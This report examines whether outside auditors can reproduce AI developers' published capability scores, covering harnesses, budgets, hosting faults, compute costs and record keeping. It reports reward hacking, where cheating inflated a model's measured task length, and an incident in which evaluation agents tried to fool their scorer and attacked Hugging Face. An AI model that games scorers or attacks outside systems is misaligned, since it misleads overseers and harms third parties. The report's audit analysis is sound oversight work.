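A claim that a model *cannot* do something covers every setup a relevant user might try. It is true if the model's highest score across those setups is below the threshold. An outsider can therefore refute the claim by testing one of them and getting a score clearly above the threshold. A score below the threshold does not settle the claim, because the outsider may have chosen a weak setup.

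Unlike a claim that a model cannot do something, a claim that it *can* is supported by one credible success. If an outsider fails to reproduce that success, weak testing effort may again be the reason.

The asymmetry depends on the high score being valid. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete tasks about 11 hours long when cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours long when it counted as success. An outsider can also inflate a score by tuning the harness on the test tasks, or by building so much expert knowledge into it that the expert has done the difficult part. In the second case, the score may be relevant to a claim about expert attackers, but not to one about beginners.

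When an auditor tries many setups, the best score is usually higher than that setup's true average. Suppose an auditor runs 20 harnesses once each, and all have a true average of 47 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs. The best result will typically be about 51 per cent, just above the threshold, by chance. The auditor can avoid this by running the winning harness again and reporting only the new runs.

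A low score from outside testers is more informative when they have put more effort into the test. If an experienced team tried several harnesses, removed the refusals, and found that the score stopped rising well before the budget ran out, a score below the threshold is real evidence for the developer's claim. A low score after a week of testing with one default harness is only weak evidence.

### A budget tied to a realistic user

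Developers can reasonably object that every claim of inability would fail with unlimited effort. In the calculation behind pass@5, a model with probability *p* of success per attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ* chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts. For any *p* above zero, this chance approaches certainty as *k* grows. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of success per attempt has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 5,000.

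A developer who claims that a model is unlikely to succeed at a task should state the budget the claim assumes and tie it to a realistic user. Suppose each attempt costs $10, roughly AISI's average for a long hacking run, and the model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts. An amateur with $1,000 can afford 100 attempts and has about a 10 per cent chance of success, while a government with $1 million is almost certain to succeed. The developer could truthfully make the claim about the amateur, but not about the government.

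Irregular proposes a related measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. In this example it is $10,000. METR (2026) suggests plotting ability against spending and expressing human work in the same units. If a hired specialist would do the job for $2,000, a model that needs $10,000 adds little to what an attacker could already buy. These calculations assume that the user can check at little expense whether an attempt succeeded. That is usually true in hacking, but it would not be true of a biological procedure if checking each attempt took weeks in a laboratory.

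The budget for a claim about what a skilled attacker could do with $1,000 should specify the tools, the working time and whether the attacker can fine-tune the model, as well as the number of tokens. The developer has a motive to set these limits too low, so the auditor should judge them before looking at the scores. If the score levels off well below the threshold before the budget runs out, the auditor can stop testing. If the score is still rising at the full budget, OpenAI's guidance is to report it as a lower bound. If the setup was strong, that score can still support a claim limited to that budget, but not a general claim that the model lacks the ability.

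A budget stated in dollars also needs a date, because AISI expects larger token budgets to become affordable as prices fall. In AISI's illustration, a model gained about 5.4 points for each doubling of tokens. If the price per token halved, $1,000 would buy twice as many tokens, and the same model's score would rise from 46 per cent to about 51 per cent, passing a 50 per cent threshold.

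## Outside reruns of scores that developers published

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its model o3 could solve more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath. The following April, Epoch AI, the research organisation that created the test, ran the newly released o3 and got about 10 per cent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that the higher figure probably came from a version that used more computing power than the public one. OpenAI had also published a lower score in December, which matched Epoch's. Whether Epoch's result supports OpenAI's claim therefore depends on which of the two figures an auditor is checking.

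Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, a larger budget or different problems. OpenAI's test had 180 problems, while Epoch's updated version had 290. If the larger set included the smaller one, the new problems cannot explain the whole gap. A model that solved 25 per cent of the 180 problems would have solved 45, so it would score 15.5 per cent on the larger set even if it failed every new problem. Separating the other two explanations would have required knowing OpenAI's settings.

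ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests AI models on puzzles, found a similar gap with a clearer explanation. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 76 and 88 per cent at two levels of computing power. In April 2025, the released model scored 41 per cent at its low setting and 53 at medium on the same set of puzzles. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's confirmation that these were different models, although both were called o3, and that the preview's computing budget was not available to customers.

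At its high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 per cent of those right. Counting the missing answers as failures would have given a score of about 30 per cent. ARC Prize left the run off its leaderboard, partly because the puzzles o3 answered tended to be the easier ones.

### Differences in harness and prompt

Several things differed at once in the o3 comparisons. ARC Prize came closer to isolating one cause in September 2026, when it tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must work out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing long tasks.

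Those two results came from different reasoning settings. At the highest setting, the scores were 62.7 and 98.6 per cent, so the harness accounts for a gap of about 36 points. The standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it wrote, while the other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between steps and used compaction. ARC Prize could reproduce the score with the right software, but an auditor with only the standard harness would have found a large discrepancy.

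The effects on software tests are smaller but still large. Epoch AI found that changing the harness moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for the open model Kimi K2 Thinking. Outsiders' harnesses also improve. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, after which models scored significantly higher (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). Anyone who had checked a developer's published scores against Epoch's earlier ones would have been using results that were too low.

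Formatting instructions in a prompt can affect scores. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on mathematics using a prompt that Z.ai supplied. The prompt asked only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence level. Scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

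### The same weights on different servers

Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its Kimi K2 models, and many companies host them. In 2025 it began checking whether those hosts ran the model properly. The check, described in EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, sends the same prompts to each host and to Moonshot's own service, then compares when the model calls a tool and whether it formats the call as required. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that some hosts reached only 61 to 72 per cent similarity with Moonshot's service.

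Those figures should not be judged against perfect agreement. In the November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists even the company's own faster service as 73 per cent or more. Checking the format of tool requests is not enough either. In the same results, every request from the host Fireworks had the right format, but the model made 1,703 requests there and 1,958 on Moonshot's service.

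An auditor who downloads the weights can have similar trouble. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that an engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM produced very different results from Moonshot's service. On the same check, Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool requests with no format errors.

Epoch found many faults when it ran open models through different hosts on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions. Some hosts rejected requests, cut answers short or enforced lower token limits than they advertised. One host did not receive the instruction that sets how long a model should reason, so OpenAI's open model gpt-oss performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Unlike in its regular evaluations, Epoch counted errors as wrong answers, which made the gaps between hosts larger. Hosts handled newer models worse than established ones, which is a problem for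 auditors, who will usually be testing new models.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* warns that short tests can hide damage from compression and errors in the server's memory of earlier text. Moonshot added a mathematics competition to its checks because long answers expose both faults.

Developers' own servers can be faulty too. In 2025, Anthropic disclosed a bug that had prevented its models from choosing the most likely tokens. Karvonen and colleagues report that it went undetected for weeks and the models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions or made obvious errors in code. If a developer ran a dangerous-capability test on such a server, the recorded score would probably be too low. An auditor who reran the test on the same server would get a similar score, and checking the weights would not reveal the bug.

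### Published scores that outsiders matched

Epoch also compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own results for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The published score for the Mistral model came from a third party. The table shows the other seven, in per cent, with the gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
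| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |

None of the gaps was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overestimation is rare. That conclusion is reasonable for large errors, but Epoch's test would have flagged only gaps of about 4 to 6 points or more. Six of the seven developers' scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven averaged 1.1 points higher. If each score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6 per cent of the time, so these results neither establish nor rule out a small general overstatement.

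One older gap remains unexplained. Anthropic reported 65 per cent on GPQA Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it released in October 2024. Epoch AI's 16 runs averaged 55 per cent, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Epoch suspects different settings, but the cause was hard to find because evaluators often don't publish their prompts and temperatures.

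CAISI has reproduced developers' scores for two Chinese models. It matched Z.ai's results for GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond and a 2026 mathematics competition, and DeepSeek's result for V4 Pro on GPQA Diamond. It ran both models' published weights on rented servers with the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2, it used a compressed copy because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers.

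CAISI used the developer's score to check its own server set-up for faults. A match found this way can be weak evidence for the developer's score, because an evaluator who gets a lower result may look for a fault, fix it and try again, but is less likely to look for one after a match. Epoch describes this kind of trial and error as normal when evaluators use outside hosts. CAISI does not state how close its scores had to be to the developer's, or how many configurations it tried. An auditor should record every attempt, including those made before the server worked properly.

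### Matching scores and wrong conclusions

DeepSeek's published results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the leading models. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. CAISI had fixed its list in advance and included tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of them private. An evaluator who reran every test in DeepSeek's report could have matched every score without discovering this difference.

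A test can also contain mistakes that every rerun repeats. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. The o3 scores from both OpenAI and Epoch came from earlier versions.

SWE-bench Verified has a different fault. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test after finding evidence that some of the problems and solutions were in models' training data. An auditor's rerun would not correct for this, because a model that has memorized a solution can reproduce it in the rerun too.

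### Published scores that changed

An auditor also needs to know which version of a published score to check. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra to track changes over about a day. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back to 4.2. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that OpenAI had not published the number of questions in that test. Without that number, an outsider cannot calculate how much of the change could be chance.

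On the hardest part of FrontierMath, the page first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 87.8 per cent, then 78, then 83. These scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of the 41 private problems in that part. Runs conducted honestly could easily differ by this much. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, harness and run.

OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent. It later considered changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The lower score is more useful to a customer comparing products, but the higher one is a better estimate, though possibly still too low, of what the model could do if an attacker obtained its weights.

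OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 score for Astra rose from 98.6 per cent in a draft for journalists to 99.99 per cent on the published page. ARC Prize measured 98.6 per cent at Astra's highest reasoning setting and 99.9 per cent two settings lower, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better setting. OpenAI's page stated that scores were the highest at any effort level.

### Causes of the gaps

The table gives one example of each cause. The examples for budget, serving and chance measure the effect of changing the conditions and do not check a developer's score.

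| Cause | Example | Difference in score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Preview and released versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, each at its low setting; the budget also differed | 35 points | ARC Prize |
| Task version | GPT-5 Mini on SWE-bench Verified, with and without 16 unreliable tasks | 0.1 points | Epoch AI |
| Harness | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 at its highest reasoning setting | 36 points | ARC Prize |
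| Budget | GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness, at low and at maximum effort | 45 points | ARC Prize |
| Serving | A MiniMax model on a test of customer-service agents, through two different interfaces | 23 points | MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI |
| Scorer | Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, where badly formatted answers earn nothing | 10 points below random guessing | Epoch AI |
| Chance | gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond; prompts and temperatures varied, but identical set-ups spread about as widely | 6 points | Epoch AI |

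These sizes are examples rather than averages. Changing the task version made almost no difference for GPT-5 Mini but might explain several points of the o3 gap on FrontierMath.

Published and outside scores differed widely in four of the comparisons: two for o3, one for Astra and one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A different checkpoint or set-up explains the ARC-AGI gaps for o3 and Astra, and probably most of o3's FrontierMath gap. The cause of the Sonnet gap is unknown. None of the four comparisons showed that a score had been recorded incorrectly.

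Some misleading records came to light without an outside rerun. OpenAI revised its own launch page. In 2025, Meta denied reports that it had boosted Llama 4's scores by testing an internal version of the model, but its former chief AI scientist Yann LeCun later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, according to Forlini. Epoch found no significant gap between its own score for Llama 4 Maverick on GPQA Diamond and Meta's, so a match on one test gives little assurance about a developer's other scores.

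A difference in set-up should not automatically excuse a developer. A score can be accurate for an internal model and still mislead readers if the developer presents it as the public model's score. The auditor should ask whether the developer disclosed the difference and whether the score came from the model named in the claim.

These cases cannot provide a reliable error rate, because large gaps attract press coverage and reruns that find nothing unusual may never be published. Epoch's GPQA comparison is less exposed to this bias because Epoch chose the models by their performance, regardless of the gap. It found no significant gap in seven self-reported scores, but if those seven were a random sample, the true rate of significant gaps could still be as high as 35 per cent. The seven scores also come from one public multiple-choice test, which is much easier to repeat than a long agent test.

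### Reruns of dangerous-capability tests

The developer's score was higher in all four cases with a large gap, so this evidence is most useful for detecting exaggerated scores. With dangerous capabilities, the main worry is that the developer's score is too low, and outsiders' mistakes tend to hide this. A faulty server, strict scorer or weak harness usually lowers the outsider's score too, so two poor tests may agree.

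Developers often publish no dangerous-capability score for outsiders to rerun. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, so CAISI's hacking tests provided new evidence but did not check an existing score. The same was true when CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares the model with its rivals, not with any score from Moonshot. Kimi K3 completed the simulated company attack "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average. Because of how the model was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their hacking tests.

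Even where scores exist, results from two benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. OpenAI reported scores of 5.5 and 11.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol on its internal version of ExploitBench, while the older GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 per cent on CAISI's version. The gap seems far more likely to come from differences in tasks or scoring than from the newer model being so much worse at hacking.

The closest these reports come to repeating a dangerous-capability test is with GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench. CAISI's report of 8 July gave the model a score of 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9 points, while the joint report of 23 July gave it 24 per cent. Both describe a test with 41 tasks, and neither explains the difference in scores. If the second score has a similar standard error, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in twenty-five. An auditor would need the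 run logs to find out whether the institutes had changed the harness, the settings or the scoring.

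## Compute cost and access to the original model

The institutes that tested GLM-5.2 could download its weights. For most leading models, an auditor has to get the checkpoint from the developer. Someone has to pay for the computing in either case. An auditor with more money can do more runs, but can't get a checkpoint that the developer has deleted.

### Adding up the cost of a run

The cost of one run is roughly

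cost = *N* × *k* × (*m* + *h* + *s*) + *F*

where *N* is the number of tasks and *k* the number of attempts at each. For each attempt, *m* is the charge for using the model, *h* the cost of hosting the test environment and *s* the cost of scoring. *F* is the one-off work of getting the evaluation to run at all.

Providers charge by the token, and they charge more for text the model writes than for text it reads. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so providers store that text in a cache and charge less for reading it again. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares commercial models, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output. Storing text in the cache cost $12.50 per million tokens, and rereading it cost $1.

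The table applies these prices to one attempt at each of the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond and the 500 coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified. For the science questions, it uses Astra's average output of 27,000 tokens per task at its highest reasoning setting in Artificial Analysis's tests. For the coding tasks, it uses the average of about 426,000 tokens and 31 tool calls per attempt across Bjarnason and colleagues' 60,000 attempts. The split of those tokens between input and output is an assumption, as are the hosting cost and the cost of human reading, which is based on half an hour at $100 an hour for each of 50 transcripts.

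| Part of the cost | 198 science questions | 500 coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| New text read, per attempt | 300 tokens, under $0.01 | 30,000 tokens, $0.38 |
| Text reread from the cache, per attempt | None | 381,000 tokens, $0.38 |
| Text written, per attempt | 27,000 tokens, $1.35 | 15,000 tokens, $0.75 |
| Model charges for the run | $268 | $753 |
| Hosting | None | $50 |
| People reading transcripts | None | $2,500 |
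| Total | $268 | About $3,300 |

Running the science questions costs less than a day of an engineer's time. For the coding tasks, the largest cost is human reading. Without the cache discount, the model charges would rise to about $2,430.

The coding estimate is probably too low for a leading model, because Bjarnason and colleagues used smaller open models. In Artificial Analysis's coding tests, Astra cost $7.09 per task at its highest setting. At that rate, one run of 500 tasks would cost about $3,500 in model charges alone. Nine runs, roughly the number needed to detect a 2-point gap, would cost about $32,000.

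Cache prices can determine the cost of a very long attempt. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs at least $50 with Astra, even if the agent reads nearly all of them from the cache. Forkast reports that Anthropic cut its cache price for Claude Fable 5.1 from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens in September 2026, which lowers that model's minimum for the same number of tokens to $12.50.

Most attempts stop well before the limit, so AISI's average of about $10 per attempt is reasonable for the 200-task example. One run would then cost $2,000, and the six runs needed to confirm the score to within 4 points would cost $12,000. Confirming a recorded score one point below the threshold would take 64 times as many runs and cost $768,000.

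### Published bills

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects what evaluators have paid. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a research project that tests agents under common conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts covering nine models and nine tests. The average was less than $2 per attempt, but costs varied widely. The table gives the cost of running one model or agent on one test.

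| Test | What the model or agent does | Cost of one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 software bugs | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answers questions using the web and other tools | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 data science competitions, with 24 hours for each | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicates 20 machine learning papers | About $9,500 |

Some of these costs include more than model charges. About half the MLE-Bench cost is for rented chips, because the agent trains its own models. Scoring can also cost more than running the test. PaperBench uses a language model to mark each replication against a long list of criteria, which costs $66 per paper with OpenAI's o3-mini. With the larger o1, marking would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, roughly twice the cost of the replication attempts.

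An auditor cannot budget for a rerun without knowing the developer's harness. In one comparison of agent set-ups, costs for identical tasks differed 33-fold. Higher spending does not reliably bring a higher score. On a web-browsing test, one combination of harness and model cost $1,577 and scored 40 per cent, while another cost $171 and scored 42 per cent.

These sums are large for a university group or a small non-profit, though small beside the $1 million or more that Brundage and colleagues estimate for an audit that includes reruns. Eight runs of everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would cost about $320,000. Developers can reduce the expense by giving auditors free use of their models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such credits as one way the company compensates outside assessors, with a promise that no payment depends on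 the results. The auditor still depends on the audited company for the credits, so it is safer to agree on the number of runs before the first result comes in.

### Cheaper scores and longer tests

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

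Other estimates are lower or vary more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the annual fall at 5-fold to 10-fold. It also cites work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye find that the decline slows from 66 per cent a quarter when a model first reaches a score to 32 per cent two years later.

These figures track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so they don't give the price of rerunning an old evaluation. An auditor checking a score recorded for o3 has to run o3. GPT-5.6 Luna would cost a tiny fraction as much, but its score would be no evidence of whether the o3 record was accurate. The auditor can use a cheap model to find faults in the harness before paying for the o3 runs.

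Dangerous-capability tests mostly concern new models, which often cost more to use than the ones they replace. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra used fewer tokens, but each task still cost about 60 per cent more at the highest setting.

The tests are also getting longer. AISI has raised its token limit on some hacking tests from 2.5 million to 100 million, a 40-fold increase. Even if prices for the model under test fell 13-fold over the same period, an attempt that used all the tokens allowed would cost about three times as much as before. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year.

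Delaying the audit would therefore reduce the cost of finding out whether *some* model has a capability, but it would reduce the cost of checking a particular record much less. It would also bring the audit closer to the date when the developer withdraws the model.

### Rerunning only the uncertain tasks

An auditor can save money by leaving out tasks whose outcome seems predictable. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes a filter that keeps only tasks that earlier agents solved between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. This filter cut the cost of agent tests by a factor of 2 to 3.5 while ranking agents in nearly the same order. For ordinary question sets, which are already cheap to run, researchers have achieved reductions of 100 to 200 times.

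Keeping the order is a weaker requirement than checking a score. Suppose that in the 200-task example the model always solves 40 tasks, never solves 72 and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 88. Rerunning only those 88 would capture all the chance variation between runs and would cost $880 instead of $2,000.

The sample would miss any error among the 72 failures, and those are the errors that should worry a safety auditor most. If a time limit or a strict scorer had turned 16 successes into failures, the correct score would be 50 per cent and the model would have reached the threshold. The auditor could attempt a random 20 of the 72 for another $200. That sample would include at least one of the 16 affected tasks more than 99 per cent of the time, but the auditor would notice the error only if the new set-up did not have the same fault.

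The method also needs results from several earlier runs, because a task the model failed once may be one it would almost always fail or one it would pass about half the time. If the developer recorded only one run, a random sample from all 200 tasks is safer.

### Evaluations that money cannot repeat

Some evaluations measure people as well as models. In an uplift trial, one group attempts a task with the model's help while a control group has only ordinary resources such as the internet. If 40 per cent of 50 people succeed with the model and 20 per cent of another 50 succeed without it, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 9 points. An exact repeat of the trial could plausibly produce anything from a 5-point disadvantage to a 45-point benefit.

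The repeat would also need new participants, because the original ones have practised the task. A control group recruited a year later might have access to better search engines and free AI models, so the measured benefit could shrink even though the tested model had not changed.

Expert judgement is no easier to reproduce. For GPT-5 and an earlier agent product, OpenAI had specialists try their own biological scenarios on a version that did not refuse requests and rate how much that version would help a novice. A second panel would bring different scenarios and standards, so its work would amount to a new study. An auditor could still inspect the instructions, the ratings and OpenAI's summary of them.

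In other evaluations, only the human part is hard to repeat. METR's RE-Bench compares AI agents with human experts on seven research engineering tasks. Renting the chips for one pass by an agent costs between $140 and $840. The human results come from 71 attempts of up to eight hours each. Repeating them could take up to 568 hours of skilled work, which would cost about $57,000 at $100 an hour. An auditor could rerun the agent and inspect the records of the human attempts.

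The biological processes in a laboratory study limit how quickly an auditor can repeat it. The auditor would also need a suitable laboratory, trained staff and safety approval. Repeating the most dangerous experiments may be unwise regardless of budget.

Large fine-tuning experiments need equipment and expertise that few outsiders have. OpenAI gave this as its reason for asking assessors to review, rather than repeat, its attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible through training. Anyone could download the gpt-oss weights after their release, but repeating such an experiment would still require that equipment and expertise.

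### Tests on versions that customers never receive

In early 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire money and other resources. The center had access to early versions of the model but could not fine-tune them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reported that those versions were ineffective at the task. It also acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require testing the final model, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better.

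Anyone who later repeated those tests on the public GPT-4 would have been testing a different checkpoint. A higher score could have reflected the extra training, so it would not have shown that the Center recorded its results wrongly.

Outside testers now get more access to models. Charnock and colleagues cite recent assessments of pre-release checkpoints, variants that do not refuse requests, and developers' most advanced internal models. OpenAI also gives some testers the model's written reasoning. By default, though, it offers access to models meant for release, and it provides deeper access when it thinks the evaluation needs it. An auditor who had access before release may not be able to use the same checkpoint a year later.

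Developers of closed models do not normally sell variants without refusal training, so an outsider cannot try to reproduce a score from such a variant without the developer's help. Contract terms can also limit what the auditor may report. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require its written approval before publication. OpenAI describes this as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, but an auditor whose rerun contradicted OpenAI's own result would still need its permission to publish.

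### Changed and retired models

Even a released model can change while its name stays the same. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir et al., 2025) gives this as one reason why studies using language models are hard to reproduce. It cites an examination of 85 papers that relied on language models, 18 of which used OpenAI's models and supplied supporting materials. For 13 of the 18, the materials were too incomplete to run, so those attempts failed before a change in the model could affect the results. The other five had materials complete enough to run, but none fully reproduced the original results.

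A model can also become unavailable soon after its release. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 the highest score on its main index and noted that the model was "currently unavailable". It had tested Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. An auditor repeating that test would need both models and the rule for switching between them.

Planned retirement at least gives auditors a deadline. Anthropic's policy is to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own service in October 2025, a year after releasing the version whose published GPQA Diamond score was 10 points above the score Epoch AI measured. Outsiders can no longer investigate that gap through Anthropic's service unless Anthropic reopens access.

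Anthropic should still have the original weights of any model it has released publicly, because in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) it promised to keep them for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models that see significant internal use from then on. It does not clearly cover a checkpoint that was tested and then replaced before release, or a variant without refusals that was made only for evaluation, and a recorded dangerous-capability score may come from one of these. The promise also does not oblige Anthropic to let an auditor use the weights.

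Storing an old model's weights costs too little to justify deleting them. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes at 16 bits per weight. At a typical cloud price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, keeping it for five years would cost about $2,400. Running it again is harder because it would take engineers who could get the old software working and about 32 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, which would cost about $80 an hour at the rental price used in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*.

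Security is a better reason for restricting access. A thief could steal any stored copy, and a copy without safeguards is more dangerous than the public model. But a developer can protect the model and still allow a rerun by encrypting the weights, keeping them offline and having the auditor come to the developer's premises, where the developer runs the model for them.

### The Hugging Face investigation

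In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym when the agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents were looking for ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate on its premises for six days in total.

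About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on one internal model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a research prototype not intended for release. The investigators could not query it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access", and that its own researchers could not use it either.

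There was an obvious case for shutting the model down, since it had just taken part in an attack on another company. OpenAI encrypted the model, so the weights presumably still exist, and a later experiment may be possible if OpenAI agrees. For the time being, the investigators could read what the agents had done but could not run the model under different conditions. For example, they could not directly test whether the same model would have joined the attack if its task had been solvable.

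The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 per cent of the agents, and used it mainly to analyse the records. OpenAI turned off the filters that had blocked some of this work and raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The investigators could not search OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves, but OpenAI supplied further datasets on request.

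METR estimates that the analysis used about $400,000 of free credits. The investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, so the analysis used about $300 per transcript. AISI's long hacking attempts cost $10 on average, so the same sum would pay for 40,000 of them. Inspecting transcripts is therefore not always cheaper than rerunning an evaluation, although this incident was unusually complicated and most evaluations produce far less to read.

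Repeating the original evaluation would have required more than access to the model. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, and many of them found each other through a shared store of software packages. Each agent's results partly depended on messages from the others. A faithful rerun would have needed the same store, a similar group of agents and a safe replica of the outside systems they attacked.

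### Scorers, packages and websites

An exact rerun can become impossible even when the checkpoint is still available. If the developer used a commercial model as the scorer, the provider may change or retire it before the audit. The auditor can score the answers with a newer model, but any difference in the results may then be due to the new scorer. To measure that effect, the auditor can have the new scorer score the developer's stored transcripts and compare its scores with the recorded ones.

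Software packages cause similar trouble. A harness may download the latest version of a library each time it starts, or depend on an old version that its maintainers have since removed. If the program then fails to start, the problem is easy to notice. A package that still works but behaves slightly differently is worse, because it can change the score without producing an error. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found environmental errors in roughly 40 per cent of runs on two of its tests, so an auditor should check for such errors before attributing a failure to the model.

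Live websites are the hardest part of an evaluation to recover. A saved copy of a page preserves its text, but may not reproduce search results, logins or the site's response when the agent submits a form. If the developer did not build a working replica during the original evaluation, the auditor can run the agent on today's web and get a useful new result, but cannot properly check the old score.

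### What to keep, and for how long

A rerun needs all these parts, so it is possible only until the developer discards one of them. If the developer keeps the weights for ten years but the test environment for only one, the evaluation can be rerun only during that first year.

| Part | What the developer should keep | How it usually gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Tested checkpoint | Weights of the exact version, including any variant without refusals | A later checkpoint replaces it before release |
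| Serving software | The program that ran the model, its settings and a record of the chips | Updates for newer models and hardware |
| Tasks and harness | The exact code, prompts, answer keys and any seeds | Later corrections overwrite the original |
| Scorer | Scoring code; the weights of a scoring model where possible; its original verdicts | The provider changes or retires the model |
| Environment | Images of the test machines, copies of all packages, replicas of websites | Downloads disappear and websites change |
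| Human trials | Protocol, recruitment rules and anonymised individual results | Only the summary survives |

Individual results belong with these parts, because the auditor needs to compare the rerun with them. Epoch AI stores the prompt, response and score for every question in its evaluations and shares code. A developer that must keep dangerous material private can still store the same records internally.

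At a minimum, the developer would need to keep everything until the next audit has finished and the auditor and developer have resolved any disagreement. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so this could easily be more than a year after the test. A better rule would match the period Illinois sets for keeping audit reports, which is as long as the developer offers the model and five years afterwards. For a checkpoint the developer never released, the five years could start when the developer last relies on the checkpoint's score for a decision.

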